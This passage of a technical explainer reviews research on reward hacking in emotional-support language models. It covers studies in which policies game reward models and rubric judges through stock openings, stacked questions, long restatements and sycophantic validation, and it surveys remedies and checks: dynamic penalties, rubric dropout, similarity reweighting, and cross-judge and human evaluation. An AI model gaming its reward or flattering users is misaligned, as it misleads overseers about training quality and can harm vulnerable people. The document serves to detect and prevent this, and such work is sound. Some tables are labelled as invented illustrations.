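|---|---|---|---|
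| Clinical accuracy and competence | Correct use of therapeutic knowledge, suited to the patient | 3.66 | 3.54 |
| Ethical and professional conduct | Appropriate boundaries, respect and inclusiveness | 4.13 | 3.98 |
| Assessment and response | Understanding the patient and adapting to them | 3.60 | 3.37 |
| Therapeutic relationship and alliance | Building a collaborative relationship | 3.76 | 3.51 |
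| AI-specific communication quality | Natural wording, free of repetition and templates | 3.29 | 2.52 |
| Mean | | 3.69 | 3.39 |

Scores fell on all five axes, so the policy wasn't trading one of these qualities for another. About half of the total drop came from the last axis, and the replies show why. The share that opened with "Okay" grew from almost zero to about 60%. By the end, over 90% of replies had at least one of 20 bad habits the researchers' system had identified, and the average reply had more than four. The habits included asking several questions at once, restating the user's words at length, and giving reassurance nobody had asked for.

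Few of these habits do much harm when they occur only occasionally. Reflecting what someone said is one of Linehan's levels of validation, and the psychologists may well have preferred replies that did it. But the reward model scored each reply separately, so it could not detect that the policy was opening most of its replies to other people the same way.

### Penalties written during training

Baldo and colleagues' remedy, called Dynalize, adds penalties for such habits as they appear. The reward becomes

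r = r_RM − λ × (h1 + h2 + …)

where r_RM is the reward model's score, each h is 1 if the reply shows a listed habit and 0 if it doesn't, and λ is 0.5. On this reward model's scale, a lead of 0.5 means that a psychologist would prefer the higher-scoring reply with a predicted probability of 62%. A single penalty can therefore cancel a mild preference, and four can cancel a strong one (88%).

The list of penalties changes during training:

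1. Every five steps, a large language model, GLM 5.2, reads 32 recent replies with their scores. Labels tell it which replies scored above their group's average, because those are the ones that training reinforces.
2. It looks for flaws that the high-scoring replies share, and describes each flaw so that a judge can check for it in a single reply. It needs examples from at least two groups.
3. A second pass rejects proposals that overlap with existing penalties. At most one new penalty joins the list each time.
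4. A smaller model checks every reply in training against the whole list.
5. A penalty leaves the list when no sampled reply in a training step triggers it.

A penalty added after a habit has become universal would have no effect on the policy, because a penalty changes advantages only when some replies in a group incur it and others don't. If all 16 replies in a group open with "Okay", each loses 0.5 and no advantage changes. If ten of them do, the penalty lowers the advantage of those ten by 0.19 and raises that of the other six by 0.31. In the experiment, "Okay" spread just as fast with Dynalize as without it until a penalty covering it was added to the list.

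The MindEval score at the last step was 3.80 with Dynalize and 3.37 without it. The average reply showed fewer than two of the 20 habits. In one test conversation, the user said their irritation had taken over. The policy trained without penalties retold the user's week, offered three exercises to try at a family brunch that morning, and asked what would feel workable. The policy trained with Dynalize asked what had happened as the irritation built up.

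Stopping training at the best checkpoint, which scored 3.69, would have been a simpler remedy. Dynalize scored only 0.11 higher than that at its last step and 0.23 higher at its own best checkpoint (3.92). But stopping at the right moment requires repeated testing on a trusted benchmark, and the exact moment matters less with Dynalize.

GLM 5.2 wrote the penalties, played the patients and judged the conversations, so it may have favoured a policy trained to avoid the flaws it had penalised. Two other judge models rated the same conversations and also scored Dynalize higher over the last quarter of training, by 0.46 and 0.64 points, compared with 0.45 for GLM 5.2. Another possible source of bias is that the two papers share several researchers from the company Sword Health. MindEval also leaves out imminent self-harm and other emergencies, so its scores can't show whether the penalties improve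 or worsen replies in a crisis.

The method also helped in creative writing, where training on a reward model alone led the policy to use the word "galactic" in almost every story, whatever the prompt.

### Longer conversations and more training data

Training on longer conversations did not stop the reward hacking. Baldo and colleagues had the policy write up to four replies to a simulated user and rewarded it for the average score. This might have helped if the reward model was vulnerable because it judged replies to conversations that the policy hadn't written. A reward model that reads the policy's last three replies could, for example, penalise a fourth "Okay". But the MindEval score again rose and then fell while the reward model's score kept rising, and some of the same habits appeared, including stacked questions.

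They also tried to correct the reward model. Dynalize had produced a list of the model's weaknesses and thousands of replies that exploited them, which should help with retraining. Each new training pair matched a reply that triggered no penalties and scored highly under the original reward model with a reply to the same conversation that triggered at least one penalty. They added about 15,000 such pairs to the original 30,000 or so and trained a new reward model.

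A new policy hacked this reward model too. Baldo and colleagues describe its habits as mostly different from the old ones, though stacked questions and long restatements reappeared. One new habit was ending a conversation with a bare "Night." or "Talk soon." The added pairs may have overcorrected, since many of the old penalties were for long-winded replies.

The new reward model chose the psychologists' preferred reply in 78.61% of test pairs, compared with 78.48% for the original. This accuracy is a poor measure of how easy a reward model is to exploit, because the test pairs are a fixed sample, while training keeps moving the policy toward whatever replies score well. Zhang and colleagues, who built the companion model Echo-N1, also warn that accuracy on held-out examples isn't enough.

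### Penalties that misfire

Each penalty is also a component of the reward, so it can be wrong in the same ways as any other. One of the 20 penalties applies when a reply plans for "tomorrow" or "the next time" although the user was writing about the present or the recent past. Reply B suggests waiting a day to someone who has just described being shut out again, so a judge could easily apply this penalty to it. In the running example, where rewards lie between 0 and 1, a deduction of 0.1 would lower B from 0.73 to 0.63. Reply A, which supports resigning tonight, would then rank first with 0.67.

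Penalties can also overlap. Despite the check for duplicates, four of the 20 have slightly different wording but all penalize explaining why an exercise works. When two of them are active, a response can lose a full point for a single explanation. The policy would then learn to avoid these explanations even when understanding an exercise would make the user more willing to try it.

Some of the penalties come close to forbidding validation. In the run with the retrained reward model, one penalty applied to replies that open by paraphrasing the user and then ask a question. Counsellors use this technique deliberately and call it reflective listening. The penalty was meant for empty paraphrases, but a judge that checks one reply at a time has to decide which ones are empty. Having a clinician read each new penalty before it takes effect would be sensible, and it is feasible with only 20 in a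 run.

### Judge errors and gaps in the rubric

Policies also hack judges that work from prompts. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026), a small judge model supplied the reward for imitating human conversation. Much like the counselling model, the policy learned to write overlong replies, needlessly reaffirm what the other person had said and ask unnecessary questions. Adding a reward based on length led to other hacks. The same hacks worked less well on a much stronger judge, which suggests that the small judge's weakness contributed to the problem.

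A written rubric should make a judge harder to fool, because the judge has to check specific criteria. The best evidence on whether it does comes from medical and scientific questions. According to Huang and colleagues, developers of empathetic dialogue models also train on rubrics, usually with the same rubric for the whole conversation.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two problems. The judge can credit a reply for a criterion it doesn't meet, or the rubric can leave out something important even when the judge applies it correctly.

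To measure judge errors, researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B with either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B). Every 25 steps, they checked the criteria for which the policy had just begun to earn credit, and counted a credit as wrong if three frontier models from different companies all rejected it. On medical questions, the share of wrong credits rose from 39% to 65% during training with the weak judge, but stayed between 15% and 21% with the stronger one.

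The errors fell into three groups of similar size. For example, if a support criterion says a reply should acknowledge the user's hurt and leave the decision about resigning open, a judge might accept a reply that does only one of these, give credit for an acknowledgement that is only implied, or accept a remark on the same general topic, such as a comment about difficult managers. The stronger judge made about a seventh as many errors, but in much the same proportions.

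A stronger judge did not solve the second problem. Mahmoud and colleagues used the three frontier models to compare answers from the medical model trained with the stronger judge with those from the untrained model. With the rubric, the frontier models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts, but without it they preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. On a scale of 1 to 7, training had improved completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

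This looks partly like a trade-off, because completeness did rise. Mahmoud and colleagues call it hacking because the rubric was supposed to represent the overall quality of an answer, which fell. Both descriptions can be right, because a component can measure its own quality accurately while the policy hacks a total that omits other qualities that matter. This resembles the way weighted sums let a gain on one criterion offset a loss on another, except that here the missing qualities have little or no weight.

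The likely reason is that rubrics mostly list things to include. In the rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues examined, 90.2% of the weight went to criteria that reward an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. Only 8.6% went to criteria that check whether a claim is true or require something to be absent. During training, the model met more of the first kind of criteria (up from 27.6% to 42.5%) and slightly fewer of the second (down from 51.6% to 49.6%). This is a correlation, and nobody has tested whether rebalancing the weights would prevent the decline.

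Emotional support seems at least as exposed to this problem. A designer can easily list what a good reply should contain, but not all the ways it can sound glib, intrusive or long-winded. Dynalize adds criteria against such faults after the policy starts to show them.

### Leaving out criteria at random

A policy can learn one shortcut and use it for thousands of steps if every criterion earns the same reward each time. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) try to prevent this by scoring replies on only part of the rubric. At each training step, they remove a random 30% or 50% of a prompt's criteria but always keep at least three. They score all replies in a group on the same remaining criteria, so the comparison stays fair. The method needs no extra calls to the judge.

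On average, randomly removing criteria shrinks a reply's lead over its group by a constant factor, which GRPO cancels when it divides by the standard deviation. But the lead varies more when it comes from fewer criteria. Suppose two replies each beat their group by one point, the first through a single criterion and the second through ten criteria worth 0.1 each. If each criterion has a 50% chance of removal, the first reply's lead is one point half the time and zero otherwise, while the second reply's lead usually stays between 0.3 and 0.7. Improvements across many criteria therefore give a steadier training signal than a trick that exploits one. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition and don't claim to have shown that it explains their results.

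They trained models on medical and scientific questions with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and had a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, grade answers to new questions every 20 steps. These are the stronger model's grades for the largest policy, Qwen3-8B, in percent:

| Criteria removed | Medicine, peak | Medicine, steps 400–600 | Science, peak | Science, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
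| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Without dropout, the training judge's grade for the medical answers climbed to 72% while the stronger model's grade declined. Dropout hardly changed the peaks but slowed the decline that followed. With dropout, the science scores still fell by 16 to 18 points from their peak, compared with about 21 without it. Removing 60% of the criteria in the medical runs gave a slightly worse result than removing none (27.7).

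The gains in medicine are small enough to be chance. Yang and colleagues ran almost every setting only once, but they trained the 4-billion-parameter model twice on medicine with half of the criteria removed. Those two runs scored 26.2 and 23.1, while the run with all the criteria scored 23.2. The seven-point gain in science is less likely to be chance, and the smaller models also improved there.

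Dropout works less well when several criteria reward the same thing. A support rubric might require the reply to name the user's emotion, reflect their feelings and show an understanding of how they feel. If each criterion is removed independently half the time, all three disappear together only one time in eight, so a stock phrase that satisfies them usually still earns some reward. Block Dropout, a variant, groups criteria with similar wording and removes them together, so all three disappear half the time. It scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than ordinary dropout. The largest gain came from the medical runs with the 4-billion-parameter model, but ordinary dropout scored higher in an earlier pair of runs in that setting.

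For a reward with only three broad components, dropout would be a bad idea. Without helpfulness, A, the reply that supports resigning, scores 0.85 and B scores 0.70, so training would favour A on a third of the steps that removed one component. It makes more sense to keep the components and drop some of the detailed criteria within each. Yang and colleagues mention exempting criteria that must always count, which would suit a rule against encouraging self-harm, but they didn't test it.

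Nobody seems to have tried Rubric Dropout on emotional dialogue. Huang and colleagues use changing criteria, which also vary what the policy is rewarded for. These criteria outperform fixed ones, perhaps partly because they are harder to hack, but new criteria can also fit the conversation better.

### Penalising repetitive replies

Another approach doesn't require anyone to identify the bad habits. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *PEER* (a system originally named COMPEER), trained an emotional support model with GRPO and noticed that its replies grew more repetitive late in training. They therefore reduce the reward of any output that resembles the others in its group or the earlier conversation:

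new reward = reward / ((1 + τ × s_history) × (1 + τ × s_group))

Each s is an average similarity in meaning, measured by a separate language model. The factor τ is close to 1 when the group's outputs are of ordinary length and much smaller when they average only a few words, so the policy can still say "hello" and "goodbye" in the usual way.

The original reward is at most 3 points: half a point for each of three correct reasoning steps, half a point for a reply at least as good as a reference reply, and one point for correct format. Suppose three of the four outputs in a group are faultless but nearly identical, with a similarity of 0.9 to one another. The fourth has one wrong reasoning step and a similarity of 0.3 to the rest. If all four have a similarity of 0.5 to the conversation, the three faultless outputs each get 1.18 and the flawed one gets 1.28. The formula can therefore give a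 flawed output a higher reward than correct ones because it differs from them.

In the experiments, two judge models rated the variety of the replies at 67.9 out of 100 without the reweighting and 78.5 with it. The model had scored 62.6 before reinforcement learning, so even without the reweighting, the final replies were no more repetitive than at the start. With the reweighting, empathy rose slightly, from 91.0 to 92.7, and the average emotion of simulated users rose from 73.5 to 85.1, but the safety score fell from 96.3 to 91.6. One possible reason is that careful replies to people at risk are alike, with similar warnings and the same kinds of help suggested.

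The formula would probably do little about a habit like opening with "Okay". Two replies with the same first word can differ completely in meaning, and if every reply in the group opens that way, the habit lowers all their rewards about equally. The formula is better suited to a policy that repeats the same consolation in slightly different words.

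## Checking whether each component is being optimised

Penalties, dropout and reweighting are attempts to stop a policy from gaming its reward, but a designer can't tell from the total reward whether they worked. A statement such as "the model is optimising for validation" can mean four different things, and each needs its own test.

| Claim | Test |
|---|---|
| Validation is in the reward formula | Calculate its effective weight, to see whether the term has any influence |
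| The term affects what the policy learns | Remove or reweight the term, retrain, and compare the two policies |
| The validation score rises | Plot it separately from the total |
| The policy validates people better | Measure validation with an independent score, from a judge, test or person that played no part in training |

### Why the four claims come apart

With equal weights, validation has a third of the nominal weight in the running example, but an effective weight of about −3%. A designer might conclude that the term does nothing and drop it, leaving the mean of relevance and helpfulness as the reward. The advantages of the four replies then change a lot:

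| Reply | Advantage with the validation term | Advantage without it |
|---|---|---|
| A: warm, in favour of resigning | +0.08 | −0.04 |
| B: acknowledges the hurt, suggests waiting a day | +0.15 | +0.21 |
| C: dry practical advice | +0.02 | +0.26 |
| D: stock sympathy | −0.25 | −0.44 |

Without the validation term, C is reinforced most, although it hardly validates the user. The covariance between validation and the reward drops from −0.002 to −0.047, so the policy would quickly become less validating. The term was preventing this decline, but on a plot the validation score would have stayed almost flat, and the term would have seemed to be failing.

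If the designer removes relevance instead, the relevance score still has a positive covariance (0.023) with the remaining reward, because the least relevant reply, D, also has the lowest average on the other two components. The relevance score would therefore keep rising without a relevance term, so a rise in the score doesn't prove that the term caused it.

Retraining without a component settles whether it is being optimised, as in the experiments where Huang and colleagues removed parts of CARE, their system of changing rubrics. This takes a lot of compute because each component needs its own run, and preferably several. When Zhang and colleagues penalised endorsement, the same penalty lowered it in one run and raised it in another. Recalculating the advantages of saved replies, as in the table above, takes almost no compute and is a sensible first step, but it shows only the next update,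 not the combined effect of 200 updates.

A score can also rise while the quality it is meant to measure gets worse. Baldo and colleagues' counselling reward model gave the policy higher and higher scores while the policy's results on an outside benchmark fell.

### Replies that differ in one quality

Before trusting a plot of three scores, a designer should check that each score measures a different quality. One way is to edit a reply so that only one quality changes, then score both versions with every judge. The score for that quality should change, and the others should stay the same.

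Suppose the designer tries this on reply B, using the flawed helpfulness judge described earlier, which bases 30% of its mark on comfort. These invented results show how much each score changes:

| Edit to reply B | Relevance | Validation | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the acknowledgement of the hurt | 0 | −0.40 | −0.12 |
| Replace the suggestion to wait with "hang in there" | 0 | 0 | −0.49 |
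| Add "Your manager obviously wants to humiliate you" | 0 | +0.20 | +0.06 |
| Reword the reply without changing its meaning | +0.01 | −0.02 | +0.01 |

Removing the acknowledgement should not have changed the helpfulness score, but the score fell by 0.12, which is 30% of the fall in validation. The test therefore detects the helpfulness judge's hidden preference for comfort. The validation judge has a worse fault, because it rewards the added sentence about the manager, which endorses a belief that may be false. The reworded reply shows how much the scores vary by chance, so changes of that size should not be treated as real effects.

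Medical researchers used the same idea when they edited an untrained model's answers to 300 cases. They found, before doing any reinforcement learning, that deleting the key recommendation lowered the reward no more than a harmless paraphrase changed it.

It is hard to write pairs of replies that differ only in the component being tested. For example, removing an acknowledgement also shortens the reply, so a judge biased towards long replies will score it lower for its length. Adding a neutral sentence of similar length helps, as does averaging over many pairs. The designer also needs to repeat the test during training with the policy's latest replies, because a judge that scores ordinary replies well may fail on the unusual ones the policy learns to write.

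### Reading a training log

If the scores pass this test, plotting each training score next to an independent score of the same quality narrows down what is happening.

| Training score | Independent score | Likely diagnosis | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | Up | The quality has improved | Continue, and watch the other components |
| Up | Up, while another quality falls | A trade-off or an avoidable loss | Look for a policy that does well on both |
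| Up | Flat | The policy has learned the training judge's tastes, or the independent test can't register the gain | Try paired replies and a harder test |
| Up | Down | Reward hacking | Read the high-scoring replies and repair the score |
| Flat | Flat | The component has saturated, has too little influence, or is only preventing a decline | Calculate its effective weight, then retrain without it |

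Here is an invented log for a policy trained on relevance, validation and helpfulness with equal weights:

| Score | Step 0 | Step 100 | Step 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total reward | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| Relevance, training judge | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Relevance, independent | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Validation, training judge | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.88 |
| Validation, independent | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
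| Helpfulness, training judge | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Helpfulness, independent | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.45 |

All three qualities improve up to step 100. After that, the total reward keeps rising, but relevance levels off on both measures. The training judge's validation score rises by 0.18 while the independent judge's falls by 0.12, which looks like reward hacking, perhaps through a stock phrase.

Helpfulness falls on both measures after step 100, so its training score is probably sound. Users got less helpful advice and no extra comfort, since the gain in validation was false. Training still rewarded the change, because the components are summed and the 0.18 gain in the validation score outweighed the 0.08 loss in helpfulness. The designer should go back to the policy from step 100 and repair the validation judge.

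Comparing only the start with the end would have hidden most of this, since independent validation falls only from 0.55 to 0.52. A log also covers only the qualities someone chose to measure. OpenAI's tests missed the sycophancy of its GPT-4o update because none of them measured it.

### One model under three judges

All of this depends on the independent scores, and most published ones come from other language models. Huang and colleagues provide a useful check on such scores. They tested a model trained with RLVER's emotion reward on SentientBench, the benchmark of supportive conversations, under three judges:

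| Judge | Score before training | Score after training | Successful conversations | Failed conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 9.14 | 46.53 | 22.00% | 30.33% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 7.55 | 53.12 | 23.67% | 29.33% |
| GPT-5.5 | 31.94 | 64.96 | 0% | 1.33% |

The last two columns describe the trained model. GPT-5.5 gave the highest average score but recorded no successes. It judged that hardly any conversations went very well or very badly, so it looks lenient by average score and strict by number of successes. None of the three scores is close to the 79.2 that Wang and colleagues reported for their best model. An absolute score therefore means little unless we know which judge gave it.

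Comparisons between models are more reliable. Huang and colleagues tested seven models on this benchmark, and the three judges ranked them in the same order, except that DeepSeek and Gemini scored the PERM model above its untrained base (by 0.4 and 1.7 points) while GPT-5.5 scored it 4.6 points below. Judges seem to agree about large differences but not small ones, which makes it hard to measure the effect of a small weight change, such as from 0.3 to 0.35.

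The judges can also disagree about whether training helped, as they did on EMPA, a different benchmark that measures how well a whole conversation supports a particular persona. The RLVER model's score rose from 15.4 to 26.1 with DeepSeek as the judge, but went from 16.0 to 14.7 with Gemini and from 23.0 to 19.2 with GPT-5.5. The emotion reward's effect on this kind of empathy could therefore be "up", "flat" or "down" in the diagnostic table, depending on the judge.

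CARE's own lead is more robust. One of the three judges, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, belongs to the same family as the model that scored replies during CARE's training, so it might be biased towards CARE. But on SentientBench, CARE beat the RLVER model by 46 points with Gemini as judge and 45 with DeepSeek, so this bias can't explain the lead. With GPT-5.5 as judge, the lead was 32 points.

The separate scores on EQBench3, the test of emotional intelligence, show a possible loss of warmth that the overall scores hide. Under every judge, CARE scored higher overall than the RLVER model but lower on warmth. Only the drop in warmth under GPT-5.5, from 10.2 to 7.8 out of 20, is clearly larger than the variation between runs. Huang and colleagues interpret this pattern as showing that CARE mainly improves the substance of support rather than its surface style. That trade-off may well be worthwhile, but a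 designer who had promised users a warm companion would want to know about it.

### What the model does and what people choose

Counting behaviours doesn't require a judge to decide whether a reply is good. Huang and colleagues used an automatic annotator that recognises ten support strategies, including paraphrasing, validation, advice and questioning. Compared with the RLVER model, CARE's policy paraphrased and advised less and more often suggested another way to see the situation (reappraisal). When they applied CARE to MICA, a training method for long supportive conversations, the policy paraphrased less, asked more questions, gave more information and did more to encourage the user's agency.

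The new reward changed the policy's behaviour as well as its scores. Counting strategies doesn't measure whether the policy used them well or at the right moment. The count also isn't fully independent of the reward, because the same annotator had labelled the preferred replies from which CARE's rubric generator learned its weights.

The blind human comparison mentioned earlier is a better test of quality. Annotators chose CARE's reply 51.5% of the time, the RLVER model's 24.6% of the time (107 choices) and MICA's 23.9% of the time (104 choices). Random choices would have given each system a third.

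People therefore had no preference between MICA and the RLVER model, although SentientBench puts MICA ahead by 79 to 47 with DeepSeek as the judge, and by a wide margin with the other two judges. This may be because the annotators judged single replies, while the benchmark scores whole conversations, where MICA's training should help most. Or MICA may have learned to please simulated users in ways that people don't notice or value. The study doesn't show which explanation is right. The annotators gave only an overall preference, so the study also provides no separate evidence about validation or helpfulness.

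### Users who are hard to help

Most of these tests use cooperative users, who describe their problem clearly and cheer up when treated kindly. *Can You Break RLVER?* (S K, Devarajan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of difficult users, who might gaslight the model, escalate, or press it for unconditional validation. The paper tests RLVER models and untrained models of two sizes in 480 conversations.

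The best RLVER model scored 0.963 on emotional outcome, compared with 0.761 for an untrained model of the same size, and none of its conversations collapsed. It also detected the user's hidden intention 47% more often. But a separate score for tracking the user's emotional state barely changed, and the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.650).

This resembles the "up, flat" row of the diagnostic table. The emotional outcome is close to what RLVER trains on, so a high value mostly shows that the training carried over to harder users. The tracking score measures something the reward was meant to encourage but didn't score. The policy may have learned replies that improve almost anyone's mood without following each user's mood more closely. It may also track emotions without stating them, which the score would miss. S K and colleagues warn that the gap applies to this family of simulators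 and isn't evidence about the model's inner understanding or its readiness for clinical use.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Seekers Are Hard to Help*, began with people. Eight experienced counsellors played difficult clients in conversations with Chinese support systems, then described in interviews what had gone wrong. The systems missed indirect signs of risk, gave advice too early, repeated generic validation and sometimes took the client's side too strongly. From this the researchers built a simulated user that resists help, discloses little and has unstable emotions. They tested 17 systems with it and with an ordinary simulated user, and a judge rated the conversations from 1 to 5. These are the results for the strongest general model and for SoulChat2.0, the best of the specialised support models with ordinary users:

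| Rating | GPT-5.4, ordinary user | GPT-5.4, difficult user | SoulChat2.0, ordinary user | SoulChat2.0, difficult user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 5.0 | 3.1 | 4.4 | 2.0 |
| Helpfulness | 4.8 | 2.0 | 3.2 | 1.3 |
| Mood improvement | 4.9 | 1.5 | 3.2 | 1.0 |
| Safety | 5.0 | 4.1 | 4.9 | 3.3 |

GPT-5.4 scores so close to the maximum with ordinary users that further progress would barely show. With difficult users, its helpfulness score falls much further than its empathy score, and a designer who tested only with ordinary users would miss this difference between components.

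The researchers added a rating for "balanced emotional support", which is high when a reply accepts the user's feelings without agreeing blindly. GPT-5.4 scored highest at 3.5, and most of the other models scored between 2.3 and 3.1. A 3 means that a reply avoids obvious sycophancy but offers another perspective only weakly or stiffly. Such a reply might avoid agreeing with the user who wants to resign, but it would do little to help them reconsider.

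The fall in mood is probably exaggerated. At each turn, the simulator has a 30% chance of making the user's emotion worse, whatever the system writes. When the researchers switched on only this volatility, SoulChat2.0's mood rating fell from 3.2 to 1.1, nearly as low as with all the difficulties combined. The counsellors rated mood improvement at 3.7 for the general model Doubao, which scored only 1.1 with the simulated difficult user. Each system had only three conversations with counsellors, so their ratings are rough, but the gap is large. The simulator is more useful for comparing systems than for predicting how often real people would leave upset.

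### When experts disagree

Human experts also disagree with one another, so consulting them may not resolve a conflict between judges. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 replies from four language models to invented messages about mental health. The psychiatrists shared a detailed rubric and spent 90 minutes practising with it together. The table gives the intraclass correlation, roughly the share of the variation in ratings that reflects real differences between replies. Values below 0.40 usually count as poor.

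| Quality | One psychiatrist | Average of three |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.507 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.204 | 0.435 |
| Actionability and encouragement | 0.274 | 0.532 |
| Severity of potential harm | 0.186 | 0.406 |
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | 0.223 |

The first three correspond closely to the components in the running example. About 80% of the variation in a single psychiatrist's ratings of empathy and validation comes from disagreement and error. Psychiatrists disagreed most about replies that risked reinforcing hallucinations or supporting suicidal thoughts, where an error would matter most.

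Averaging scores from more raters would raise these figures. By the formula that links the two columns, about 12 psychiatrists would be needed to reach 0.75 for empathy and validation, which counts as excellent. Jafari and colleagues object that such an average reflects no expert's actual judgement. In interviews, one psychiatrist focused mainly on whether a reply could hurt someone, another on whether it would lead the person to seek help, and the third on whether it suited the person's culture. The third gave 92% of the replies a 2 out of 5 for boundaries, because few explicitly reminded users that they were talking to an AI and not a professional.

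This is a strong argument against treating an average expert rating as the truth, but a weaker one against using experts to check training, because the intraclass correlation counts a consistent difference in strictness as disagreement. If every expert rates replies from both the old and the new policy, a strict expert marks both down and the difference between the policies remains. Some disagreement would not cancel, though, because the experts probably understood the qualities differently. One psychiatrist's ratings of empathy and boundaries had a correlation of 0.90, while another's had a correlation of only 0.05. A designer should therefore report each expert's verdict on the change separately, since all three experts thinking that validation improved is far more convincing than a higher average.

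Narrower questions also help. *VERA-MH* (2026), a safety evaluation for mental health chatbots, has raters answer a structured sequence of narrow questions. It reports agreement of 0.77 between trained clinicians and at least 0.77 between clinicians and language-model judges. These coefficients aren't directly comparable with those of Jafari and colleagues, but the difference is too large to ignore. For validation, a designer could ask whether the reply conveys that the hurt makes sense, and separately whether it endorses the belief that the manager acted on purpose. Raters would probably agree more on each of these questions than on a score for "empathy", although a few narrow questions can miss much of what makes a reply comforting.

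### Judges with the same blind spots

The most serious objection to these checks is that an independent judge may share the training judge's biases, because language models learn from similar text and developers tune them towards similar preferences. If both judges overrate fluent reassurance, a policy that learns to produce it will improve on both curves even if its replies are no more supportive.

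There is good evidence that judges make the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine models on a labelling task with known answers. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, about 50 in total, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. For k judges with an average correlation of φ, the number of independent judges that would be equally informative is

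n = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

With nine judges, this gives the equivalent of 2.18 independent judges. Three judges, the number Huang and colleagues used, would be equivalent to 1.7 at the same correlation, and adding more judges would never raise the figure above 2.6.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found something similar on health questions. When a cheaper kind of judge called a decision model made an error, three language models repeated it 55.8% of the time, compared with a baseline of 27.5%. Taking the median verdict of several judges was never significantly more accurate than using the best single judge.

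Yang, Guo and colleagues, who developed Rubric Dropout, look for a growing gap between the training judge's score curve and a stronger judge's. They point out that a fixed bias in either judge can't create or remove such a gap, because it shifts the whole curve by a constant. But this check doesn't catch a weakness that both judges share, such as overrating a stock phrase. As the policy uses the phrase more, both curves rise together and no gap appears. A widening gap is therefore decent evidence of reward hacking, but the absence of one is much weaker evidence that no hacking is taking place.

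Mahmoud and colleagues propose a check that needs no outside judge. They put the rubric into the policy's prompt, sample ten replies, and compare the probability the policy assigns to those replies with and without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the policy learns to write without the rubric what it would have written with it. In four runs on medical and scientific questions, this measure correlated at 0.91 to 0.97 with the scores from a panel of three frontier models and peaked within 100 steps of them. The training judge's score peaked at or near the end of every run, so it gave no indication of when to stop training.

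However, the measure misses whatever the rubric leaves out. With a strong training judge, it kept improving until the end of training, even though frontier models grading without the rubric mostly preferred the untrained medical model. The measure can help a designer decide when to stop training, but it can't show whether the rubric describes good support.

A designer can also test the checks by planting a fault in the reward. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces a testbed that adds known biases to the training judge to study how they lead to hacking. For a support model, the designer could add 0.3 to the validation score of any reply containing "It makes complete sense", train briefly, and see whether the independent scores show that the model is exploiting the bonus. If they don't, they would probably also miss a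 similar unplanned fault.

### Outcomes in real users

Data from real users would avoid some of the biases that language models share, because it would not depend on a model's opinion of a reply. The user who wants to resign could report a day later whether they felt understood, and a month later whether they were glad about what they did. The PHQ-9, a self-report questionnaire on symptoms of depression, could track longer-term changes. These outcomes matter most for helpfulness, since a judge can only predict whether advice will work.

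Trials could also settle some of the disagreements between experts. For example, a trial could test the claim by one of the psychiatrists that a safe reply can be so cold that the person closes the chat and never tries again. But how directive an AI should be with someone in danger is partly a question of values, so trials could not settle it.

The choice of outcome matters as much as the choice of judge. OpenAI believes that thumbs-up ratings from real users helped make GPT-4o sycophantic. Time spent chatting is no better a measure, since a lonely person may stay longer with a model that does them little good. Ratings made straight after a conversation favour comfort, and only later follow-up can show whether that comfort led to a bad decision.

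To learn about one component, a designer would have to assign users at random to policies trained with and without it. This would test whether adding a validation term, for example, makes people feel more understood, and whether it makes them worse off in some other way. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a difference of a tenth of a standard deviation, the trial would need about 1,600 users in each group, and more if many drop out before the follow-up. A large company could run such a trial to compare two finished models, but not to choose among dozens of weights. Designers will have to rely on judges for that choice, and can use occasional trials to find out which judges predict the effects on users.
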